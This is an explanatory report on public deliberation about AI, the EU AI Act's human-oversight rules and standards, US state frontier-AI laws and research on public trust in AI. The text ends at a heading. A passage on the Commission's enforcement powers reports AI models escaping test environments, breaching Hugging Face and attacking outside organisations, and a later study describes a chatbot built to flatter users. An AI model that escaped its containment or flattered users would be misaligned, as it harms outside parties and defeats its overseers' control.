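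Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the 2024 forum. Researchers recruited representative samples totalling about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. As in a deliberative poll, the participants answered survey questions before and after discussing 19 proposals. About 1,000 others answered the same surveys without deliberating.

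Participants wanted people to choose actively whether an agent should remember their past behaviour, rather than have it do so by default. They wanted agents to show what they were doing, ask questions when a request was unclear, and tell people when they were responding to emotional cues. They were more comfortable with an agent helping someone manage a relationship if the other person knew about it.

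These recommendations are specific enough for an engineer to act on, and Meta could have offered most of them as settings. The Stanford summary does not report any changes Meta made as a result, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company followed the advice, rejected it, or would have designed its agents that way regardless.

### Juries and workshops outside the companies

Public bodies have run fewer exercises on AI, and most have been small. In 2019 two juries in England, each a cross-section of 18 members of the public, deliberated for five days for the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. They had to decide when an accurate AI system that nobody can explain is better than a less accurate one that people can understand. Jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations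 were at least as important as accuracy.

The regulator drew on their findings in the 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions that it published with the Alan Turing Institute. This is a modest but clear case of influence. The regulator had guidance to write and could use different answers for hospitals and employers.

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a later jury in Brussels, which had no such place to send its advice. About 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. University researchers set the question with a specialist organisation, which chose the members by lot so that they would represent the city. The jury decided which households should get power first, ranked the values behind that choice, and set conditions for using the system.

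Pop Stefanija and Heyman assessed their own jury critically. They think it let people contribute knowledge that experts lack and helped them make sense of an unfamiliar problem. However, the members were discussing how an AI system should ration electricity, which left little room to redefine the problem, for example by asking whether the city should have such a system. The format also discouraged some ways of reasoning, and some of the jury's principles risked being as general as those that experts write. Because nobody had built the system, no authority had to accept or reject the principles.

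In Amsterdam, researchers from the Technical University of Munich worked with the city government. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports on 331 completed online surveys and on workshops in 2023 with 30 people, mainly older residents and representatives of youth organisations. The organisers invited these groups, rather than choosing participants by lot, because surveys tend to miss them.

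Between 94% and 96% of residents surveyed approved of air-quality sensors in public places, while most rejected facial recognition in residential areas. Workshop participants ruled out both crime-prediction systems and sensors in private or semi-private spaces, whatever the benefits. They also rejected collecting biometric data for any of the systems they discussed.

Amsterdam publishes a register of its algorithms and has procedures for checking them for bias, so it could have applied such limits. But Fontes and Jansen cite evaluations that found the city often involved residents late, and mainly to consult them or to legitimise its policies. In Snohomish County, a residents' assembly approved 35 proposals in 2026, advising the county on AI it might actually use. In a year or two, anyone can check what the county did with each proposal.

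### The campaign for a citizens' track at the United Nations

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, so that governments negotiating about AI always hear from citizens. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly.

The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the end of that month it sent recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it began holding workshops, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

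So far the campaign has support from civil society, but governments have not agreed to give citizens a formal role. The toolkit may produce useful local assemblies even if governments never agree. If governments do agree, it will matter whether they have to respond to the recommendations or only receive them, especially since the United States has opposed the dialogue itself.

### Did anyone change their mind?

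The 2024 Meta forum provides the best evidence that deliberation on AI changes opinions, because it had a control group that would also have reacted to any AI news at the time. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants became less likely to agree that AI eases loneliness, or that agents are intrusive when they act without being asked. They became more convinced that agents save companies time and help people be creative. In several countries, they became considerably more positive about AI in general.

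Participants also used AI more afterwards. In Turkey, for example, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Readers could reasonably suspect that the deliberation, which Meta paid for, served as advertising, because a control group can't show whether the briefing materials were balanced. But participants also became more doubtful that AI could cure loneliness, which an advertiser would not have wanted, and they insisted on controls that might make agents less convenient.

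Other exercises show why a control group is necessary. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. If answers vary that much anyway, a change over a weekend may have little to do with the arguments people heard. OpenAI concluded that organisers should look for values that stay stable and repeat the process often enough to notice real changes.

The public constitution and OpenAI's 2025 survey carefully collected people's opinions but did not test whether discussion changed them. The results can still be useful to a developer, but this gap weakens any claim that they show what the public would think after hearing the other side.

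### Could developers use the results?

A recommendation is useful to developers if it specifies what they should do differently. "Be fair" does not, and neither does the most popular clause from the Collective Dialogues project, under which developers should regularly update the chosen policy as AI and people's understanding of it change. That clause had 85% support on average, perhaps because it requires so little.

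Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people for general rules and left a model to apply them. Participants could recognise their own words in the result but couldn't foresee how the model would apply them. OpenAI instead asked people about particular answers and tried to work out the general rules from their responses. Those participants judged behaviour they could see, but OpenAI had to guess which principle they had in mind.

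OpenAI tried making these guesses in two ways, using a reasoning model and a researcher who read the participants' explanations. The model could process far more rankings than a person could, but it missed something the researcher noticed, which was that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs that a user might be suicidal. OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, though this would have taken few resources compared with the rest of the project.

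Most exercises also asked about only one stage of building AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists several others at which the public might have a view, including deciding whether to build a system, which data to collect and what to train it to achieve. A small number of people usually make those choices. The company exercises took place after someone had already decided to build a chatbot or agent, and asked participants how it should behave. The Amsterdam workshops went further by letting people rule out whole uses of AI.

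### Ireland and France: how advice became law

Supporters of citizens' assemblies often point to Ireland and France as proof that governments will act on them. Neither country's government had to adopt the recommendations. The numbers show how differently the two cases turned out:

| Assembly | What members recommended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Irish Constitutional Convention, 2012–14 (66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair) | 79% supported same-sex marriage | 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum |
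| The same convention | A narrow vote to lower the minimum age for presidents | 73% of voters rejected it on the same day |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 (99 citizens and a chair) | 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66% of voters lifted the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 (150 citizens) | 149 proposals | President Macron said he accepted 146, but members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated them |

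Only a referendum can amend Ireland's constitution, so an assembly's advice had an established route to a binding decision. The whole electorate had the final say, which also answers the complaint that nobody elected the assembly's members. A government could still decline to hold a vote on a recommendation it disliked, and Irish governments shelved other proposals from the convention.

The French convention made more proposals, and they had to pass through ministries and parliament. The climate law of 2021 included several of them in weaker form. Macron's 146 acceptances and the members' mark of 3.3 are both accurate, but the first counts promises and the second reflects what members thought of the results. Similarly, when an AI company says it has adopted a proposal, someone still has to test whether its model behaves differently.

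AI exercises have had nothing like the Irish route. No outside body had to decide on the principles Anthropic's participants voted for, and OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision on those from its participants. The Democracy Levels Framework, which Bachmann and colleagues cite, ranks such arrangements from minimal consultation to collective control, and the company exercises are all near the consultation end.

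### Can advice matter if nobody has to follow it?

Landemore thinks a constitution for AI written by the world's public could gain authority without legal enforcement. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained authority over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. A company that ignored such a constitution would damage its reputation, and governments could exclude the company from joint safety research or deny it chips.

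A British regulator used the advice of its citizens' juries, and Anthropic put one principle from its public input experiment into a product that millions of people used, though neither was required to. Advice also seems to carry over from one project to the next, since OpenAI's grants led to a permanent team and then to a survey that changed the Model Spec.

But these changes were easy for the organisations to make. A principle about disability rights helps users and embarrasses nobody, and a regulator writing guidance welcomes evidence. Stronger evidence of influence would be a company delaying a launch or giving up revenue because a public deliberation recommended it, but no such case has come to light. The Irish government, by contrast, held a referendum on abortion, a subject that politicians had avoided for decades because it could lose them elections.

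The comparison with human rights also holds only if people keep invoking the text. Nobody can hold a company to recommendations it has not published, or to a promise to "consider" them. OpenAI did better than most because it released the participants' data and admitted rejecting some proposals. A company that wanted its next exercise to have more influence could say beforehand which rules are open to change, and let the participants judge whether the new wording matches what they meant.

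## How a principle becomes an enforceable rule

Even if a bank agrees that people should oversee its loan model, an inspector may have nothing to check. Before an authority can punish the bank, someone has to decide who oversees the model, how much time they need and what they must be able to change. The EU has been working on those details since 2019 and has not finished.

### From a guideline to Article 14

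The European Commission's expert group put "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements and described three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought was often impossible or undesirable. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees all the system's activity, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

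One bank could follow this guideline by having an employee approve every refusal, and another by having a manager read a monthly report. The experts had no power to impose either arrangement, and leaving the choice open made their text easier to accept.

Article 14 of the AI Act narrowed the choice. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated the final words. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness. The company that supplies the loan model must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while the bank is using it. According to the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

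- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A loan model that sends out refusals no employee can reverse would clearly fail Article 14. The article is a real improvement on the 2019 guidelines' wording, but it is narrower. It covers only high-risk systems, whereas the guidelines covered all AI. The guidelines' human in command could also ask whether the bank should use a model at all, while the Act's overseer decides case by case. Article 14 gives powers to the bank's employee but none to the applicant, who must rely mainly on data protection law to have a person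 review her case again.

The most precise rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check this by looking for two names in a log. But legislators allowed other EU or national laws to waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. In those areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

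### What a technical standard adds

Suppose one bank employee reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. Article 14 does not say whether that is effective oversight. In EU product law, such details usually go into a harmonised standard.

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write a standard. A committee drafts it, the national organisations collect public comments and vote, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the Commission cites the standard, any provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that the provider's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For high-risk systems, these can be any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, including human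 oversight, according to the Commission's request.

Providers don't have to use the standard, but one that chooses another method has to show that the method satisfies the law. The presumption that following the standard satisfies the law can also be challenged. If an inspector finds that the bank's employees cannot in fact reverse a refusal, the software company's having followed a standard is not a sufficient defense.

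The human-oversight standard exists only as a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards institute DIN published in August. It divides oversight measures into reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Separate clauses cover the time available to react, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, overloaded overseers, and testing for automation bias. These distinctions are useful because reviewing decisions afterwards may be enough for a bank, which can often correct a wrongful refusal a few days later, but would be useless for a surgical robot.

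Putting numbers into such a standard is much harder. Galisai (2026) explains in a white paper that AI systems can give different answers to the same input, depend heavily on their data and change over their working lives, and that methods for evaluating them are immature. Galisai proposes general standards that set out procedures and the evidence companies must keep, with profiles for each sector that contain the thresholds. Without a profile for lending, a software company might have to work out and document how long a reviewer needs, but could still settle on 72 seconds. An inspector could then easily check the paperwork without learning whether anyone is really overseeing the model.

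### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, and they missed that one too, according to the European Parliament.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The standards bodies approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was then the only harmonised standard under the Act. It supports Article 17, on quality management, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*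 (2026), so it does not settle what counts as effective oversight under Article 14.

Legislators responded to the delays by moving the law's own dates. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The result is Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It sets these dates for the high-risk rules:

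| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as lending and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

A grace period makes the postponement matter more than its length suggests. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A software company therefore has a reason to release its loan model by November 2027 and to avoid redesigning it afterwards. Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether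 authorities treat retraining as a significant design change.

Public comments on the human-oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about four months after it was approved. At that pace, the standards bodies would have to approve the oversight standard by early August 2027 for companies to have its protection when the lending rules begin.

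### Who checks the product

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems are currently covered by the scheme for outside assessors. The company that makes the loan model therefore assesses its own work. It also compiles the technical documentation and signs a declaration that the model complies.

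For AI inside products such as medical devices, the law on that product determines whether an outside assessor must be involved, and some manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards instead. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, and there may be too few qualified assessors for outside assessment. But in lending, it means the first independent person to examine the oversight arrangements may be an inspector who arrives after something has gone wrong.

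A company can assess oversight with a checklist or an experiment. The checklist might ask whether the software has an override button and whether the manual warns reviewers about automation bias. In the experiment, a tester could plant 100 wrongful refusals among real ones. Suppose reviewers who see only the application files catch 80 of them, and reviewers who also see the model's score catch 45. Seeing the score made reviewers miss 35 mistakes they would otherwise have caught, but the system could still pass the checklist.

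*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is meant especially to address risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data and accuracy. A good experiment should therefore include the kinds of mistakes that accuracy tests miss. Such an experiment would cost far more than a checklist, and the results from one bank might not apply at another.

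The wording of Article 14 makes it tempting to comply cheaply. The provider has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but a reviewer at a bank can be aware of it and still accept the model's answer because her manager expects a decision every 72 seconds. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In this example, the cause is the workload set by the bank, which the software company does not control. The Act requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it would help to require that they have enough time as well.

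### The inspector and the fine

Once the rules apply, national authorities will check high-risk systems that are already in use. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that legislators kept financial institutions out of the Commission's exclusive supervision, so a national authority will normally check a bank's loan model even if it runs on a large AI company's technology. The authority can ask for the technical documentation, compare it with what the bank's employees do, and order the company to correct the system or withdraw it.

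In other fields, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines, including penalties that grow until the company complies. If a national authority asks it to act against such a system, it must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't.

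Some authorities have begun to explain what they expect without waiting for the standard. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guide with measures for complying with Article 14. The guide helps companies prepare, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

A provider or bank that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The authority has to decide how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company was negligent. A finding as general as "the bank ignored human oversight" would not be upheld on appeal, but a specific one such as "reviewers could not reverse a refusal between March and June" might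 be.

Nobody can yet be fined for breaching Article 14 in lending. The duty will take effect more than eight and a half years after the expert group published its guidelines. Fines will go to the government, so an applicant who lost a house because of a wrongful refusal will have to make a separate claim for compensation.

### Why the code of practice gives no presumption

Article 14 does not apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, unless a company turns one into a high-risk system. Since August 2025, the makers of these models have had separate duties, such as documenting their models. The makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

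The Commission points companies to a code of practice on these duties and has not asked for harmonised standards. Independent experts wrote the code in 2025 after consulting AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission describes it as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but the European Parliament and Council state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

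The difference affects who bears the burden of proof. A company can use a code that the Commission has judged adequate as evidence that it complies. If the company follows a harmonised standard, the Commission must start by presuming that it complies. The code's weaker legal effect seems sensible for a voluntary document on a subject that changes so quickly, but it gives developers of the most powerful models less legal certainty than lift manufacturers, who can follow harmonised standards.

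The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The first test of the Commission's powers

The Commission soon had a reason to use its new powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

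Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

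On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

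Some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports that reading, because it requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may arise from developing them as well as from selling them.

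If the lawyers are right, the EU has detailed rules for overseeing a loan model and much weaker ones for an unreleased AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. The drafters were thinking mainly about products on a market, and wanted to leave researchers alone until they had something to sell. That is a reasonable way to regulate products like lifts, which can't harm anyone outside the workshop while they are still being built, but an AI agent can cause harm elsewhere before it is released.

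### Three American state laws

American states have taken a shorter route from principle to enforceable rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework.

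This makes part of a voluntary promise enforceable. The company still writes the promise and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons, but it can't quietly ignore what it has published.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Covered companies must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for them.

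Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also covers large developers of frontier models and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an independent audit every year, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. The audits fill the most obvious gap in California's approach, which leaves the attorney general to find out whether a company follows the framework it publishes.

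California legislated quickly partly because its law requires less. The law took effect about three months after the governor signed it and needed no technical standards, since each company supplies its own. But these laws deal with catastrophic risks, so they don't protect a loan applicant. The penalties are also small for the companies they cover. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would risk 0.01% of that revenue for one violation in California, compared with up to 3% in the EU. An attorney general could add several violations together, and bad publicity might cost the developer more than the fines.

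### Do standards bodies make the value choices?

Critics of the European route say it hands political decisions to engineers and the companies that employ them. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

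In the experiment with planted refusals, someone would have to decide whether reviewers must catch 50 of the 100 mistakes or 80. That threshold determines how many people are wrongly refused a loan so that a bank can employ fewer reviewers. A large company can pay someone to attend committee meetings for three years, while most consumer groups can't. Even reading the documents can be expensive, since DIN sells the human-oversight draft from €105.20.

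The process allows for outside input and review. CEN-CENELEC says that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Anyone could comment on the oversight draft during its consultation. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard it finds inadequate, and courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

These safeguards work better against a bad standard than a vague one. ANEC can speak in the committees but has no vote on the final text, and the Commission is unlikely to reject a standard it has awaited for years just because one threshold is missing. It would be better for engineers to decide how to measure missed mistakes and for a legislature to set the acceptable number, which it could first put to a citizens' assembly. This would add to the EU's existing delay.

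### Are the duties too heavy?

Other critics, such as Raposo, regard the AI Act as overregulation, particularly for high-risk systems. Raposo considers the changes of 2026 more cosmetic than real. On this view, duties that are excessive for a small software company in August 2026 will be just as excessive in December 2027. The company will still have to set up a quality management system, document its model and prove that people can oversee it, while a larger rival pays a department to do the same.

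One answer is that the postponement addressed a different problem. Legislators said they needed it because standards were late and authorities were missing, and extra time helps with both if the people responsible use it. They also made some duties lighter. Small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to the very smallest. The Commission can limit requirements for AI in products where another EU law already gives equal protection. Employers still have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

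Article 14's demands on providers remain in place, and they are not obviously excessive. A bank that cannot reverse its own model's refusals has a problem regardless of the law. The expensive part is proving compliance when nobody has said how much proof is enough, and a good standard would reduce that cost without weakening the duty. Raposo's criticism will look much stronger if the oversight standard is still missing in autumn 2027. Companies would then have the same argument for another postponement that legislators accepted in 2026.

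## Whether guidelines, laws and participation raise public trust

Supporters of rules like Article 14 often say the rules are worth their cost because people will not accept AI without trusting it. *Breaking the doom loop*, an article in the British trade publication Computing, argues that if we want people and businesses to trust AI, "we must legislate for it", and also recommends involving citizens. Its main example is the London borough of Camden, where residents helped write a charter on data and AI, but the article includes no measurements of residents' trust before or after.

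The claim that rules and participation raise trust is causal, so testing it requires experiments. Surveys can show how many people trust AI and what else those people believe, but not what changes their minds.

### How far people trust AI, companies and regulators

The largest recent survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Researchers questioned 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and region, though half the respondents had a university education. KPMG, an accounting and consulting group, helped pay for the study, but Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the university say they conducted it independently.

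Each person answered questions about AI in general or about one use of it: generating content, healthcare or human resources. Asked "How willing are you to trust AI?", 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and the rest were neutral. Willingness was highest for healthcare (52%) and lowest for human resources (42%). Other questions separated the technology from the institutions around it:

| What people judged | Result |
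|---|---|
| Whether AI gives accurate, reliable output and a helpful service | 65% agreed |
| Whether AI is safe, secure and ethically sound | 52% agreed |
| Big technology companies, as developers and users of AI in the public interest | 64% had at least moderate confidence in advanced economies, 84% in emerging ones |
| The national government, in the same role | 58% in advanced economies, 65% in emerging ones |
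| Whether current laws and safeguards are sufficient | 43% agreed |

"At least moderate" includes people who chose the middle of a five-point scale. In advanced economies, only 30% had high confidence in big technology companies and 26% in their government, so a company and its critics could both quote this survey accurately and give opposite impressions.

The question about governments covered how they develop and use AI, so it does not measure trust in them as regulators. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries about regulation. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not, according to Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, according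 to Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

Supporters of binding law could cite the EU's lead in trust, since it has the most comprehensive AI law of the three, but trust in a regulator also depends on politics. Among Americans surveyed, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, according to IT-Online, although both groups live under the same federal rules. Compared with other Europeans, those who support right-wing populist parties trusted the United States more and the EU less.

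Another Pew survey, of 5,119 American adults in 2026, found that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Yet 49% used chatbots, so many people must use a technology whose makers or regulators they distrust.

### Why wanting regulation is different from trusting AI

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation. This doesn't show that regulation would create trust, although politicians sometimes treat such figures as proof that it would. People may want oversight because they distrust something, as when a loan applicant wants an inspector to visit her bank. She might still distrust the bank after the visit, and might distrust it more if the inspector found serious mistakes.

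People also answered a more direct question about what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed with each of eight suggested assurances, including laws, monitoring for accuracy and a human who can override the system. Assurance by an independent third party was the least popular, at 74%. These answers are people's predictions of their own reactions, and the question made agreeing easy, because few people would say that monitoring a system for accuracy would not make them more willing to trust it.

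The survey also found a strong correlation (r = 0.67) between trusting AI and thinking that current regulation is adequate. In the researchers' statistical model, belief in the safeguards and confidence in institutions together predicted trust better than anything else, including the benefits people expected from AI. The report calls these factors "drivers" of trust, but its methods section warns that the analysis does not establish causes.

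Another of its findings makes a simple causal explanation unlikely. Of the people surveyed, 83% did not know of any law or policy in their country that applied to AI, yet 43% considered the laws sufficient. At least a quarter of all respondents therefore considered the laws sufficient without knowing of any. Many of them probably had general confidence in their country's institutions or in technology, which would raise both their trust in AI and their rating of the laws.

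Trust may also affect what people want from regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of a survey of 1,099 Americans, treats trust as a possible predictor of support for restrictions on AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between regulatory arrangements, and those who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government over private regulation. Even respondents who trusted technology companies slightly preferred government regulation, so wanting it doesn't necessarily mean distrusting the companies.

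### Why comparing countries cannot settle the question

Of the 47 countries, Finland had the lowest share of people willing to trust AI, 25%, and the highest share who thought regulation necessary, 86%. In India, 76% were willing to trust AI and 48% thought it needed regulation, the lowest share of any country. These results could mean that regulation lowers trust, that distrust makes people want regulation, or that Finns and Indians differ in some other way that explains both answers.

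Countries also differ in other ways that may affect trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, and suggest that AI may offer greater relative benefits to people in emerging economies. For example, a program that reads X-rays helps a patient more if the alternative is waiting months for a radiologist. People may also answer questions about their government more cautiously in countries where criticism is dangerous.

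Trust in AI can also vary widely between countries with the same law. Spain and Finland are both subject to the EU's AI Act, but the share of people willing to trust AI was about twice as high in Spain as in Finland.

Comparing the same countries over time removes some of these differences. In 17 countries surveyed in both late 2022 and late 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. The EU adopted its AI Act between the two surveys, yet the share of Germans who considered AI laws adequate fell from 41% to 31%. But OpenAI released ChatGPT just after the first survey, and most of the Act's requirements had not taken effect by the second, so the surveys can't show whether trust would have fallen further without the law.

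A better comparison would follow people in two similar places where only one introduces a rule. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so researchers could survey New Yorkers and residents of a neighbouring state without such a law before and after that date. They would also need to ask whether people had heard of the law, since a law nobody knows about can change trust only by changing what companies do.

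### What certificates and labels do in experiments

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether proof of quality makes people trust an AI system that invests money. In such an experiment, researchers decide at random who receives a piece of information, so other differences between people should average out.

They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. One group read about an AI adviser with no quality check. A second group's AI adviser was certified by TÜV, an organisation Germans know for its car inspections. A third group read that the AI had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input. Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that the system never recommends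 a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The last group had a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a quality check | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment among the three AI groups were small enough to be due to chance. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified AI and €50,000 with each of the other two AI advisers, but a test comparing the three groups by rank also found no significant difference. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who read about no check at all, but they did not trust it more.

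The participants then learned how the investment had done after five imaginary years. Some had gained 10% a year and others had lost 3%. This news affected their trust much more than any certificate had. A single result is weaker evidence about an adviser than a mathematical proof, since markets can fall whoever chooses the shares, but people find the result easier to understand.

The study was limited because it used imaginary money and had too few participants to rule out a very small effect. The description of the certified AI also included an honest warning that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly, which may have cancelled out some of the reassurance.

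Other evidence on labels is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI certificates also had no effect. One possible explanation they cite is that a label helps a product people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. Seals on shopping websites raised trust in one study. In another, shoppers took a seal as a sign that a website's products were good, although it covered only the site's business and security practices.

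When researchers ask people about labels, the answers are more encouraging than the results of the investment experiment. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study, most comments about trust were positive, although some interviewees worried that technical details would overwhelm ordinary users. The difference between the interviews and the experiment is a reason to be careful with the 83% who told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that assurances would help.

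Labels can also warn people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label that only identified it as AI made no significant difference. A label that warned of its flattery lowered trust in its morality by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 43rd. But the warning had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

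Labels on content have similarly narrow effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Labelling the article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for the policy or increase general worry about misinformation.

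### Do rules and public input make people more trusting?

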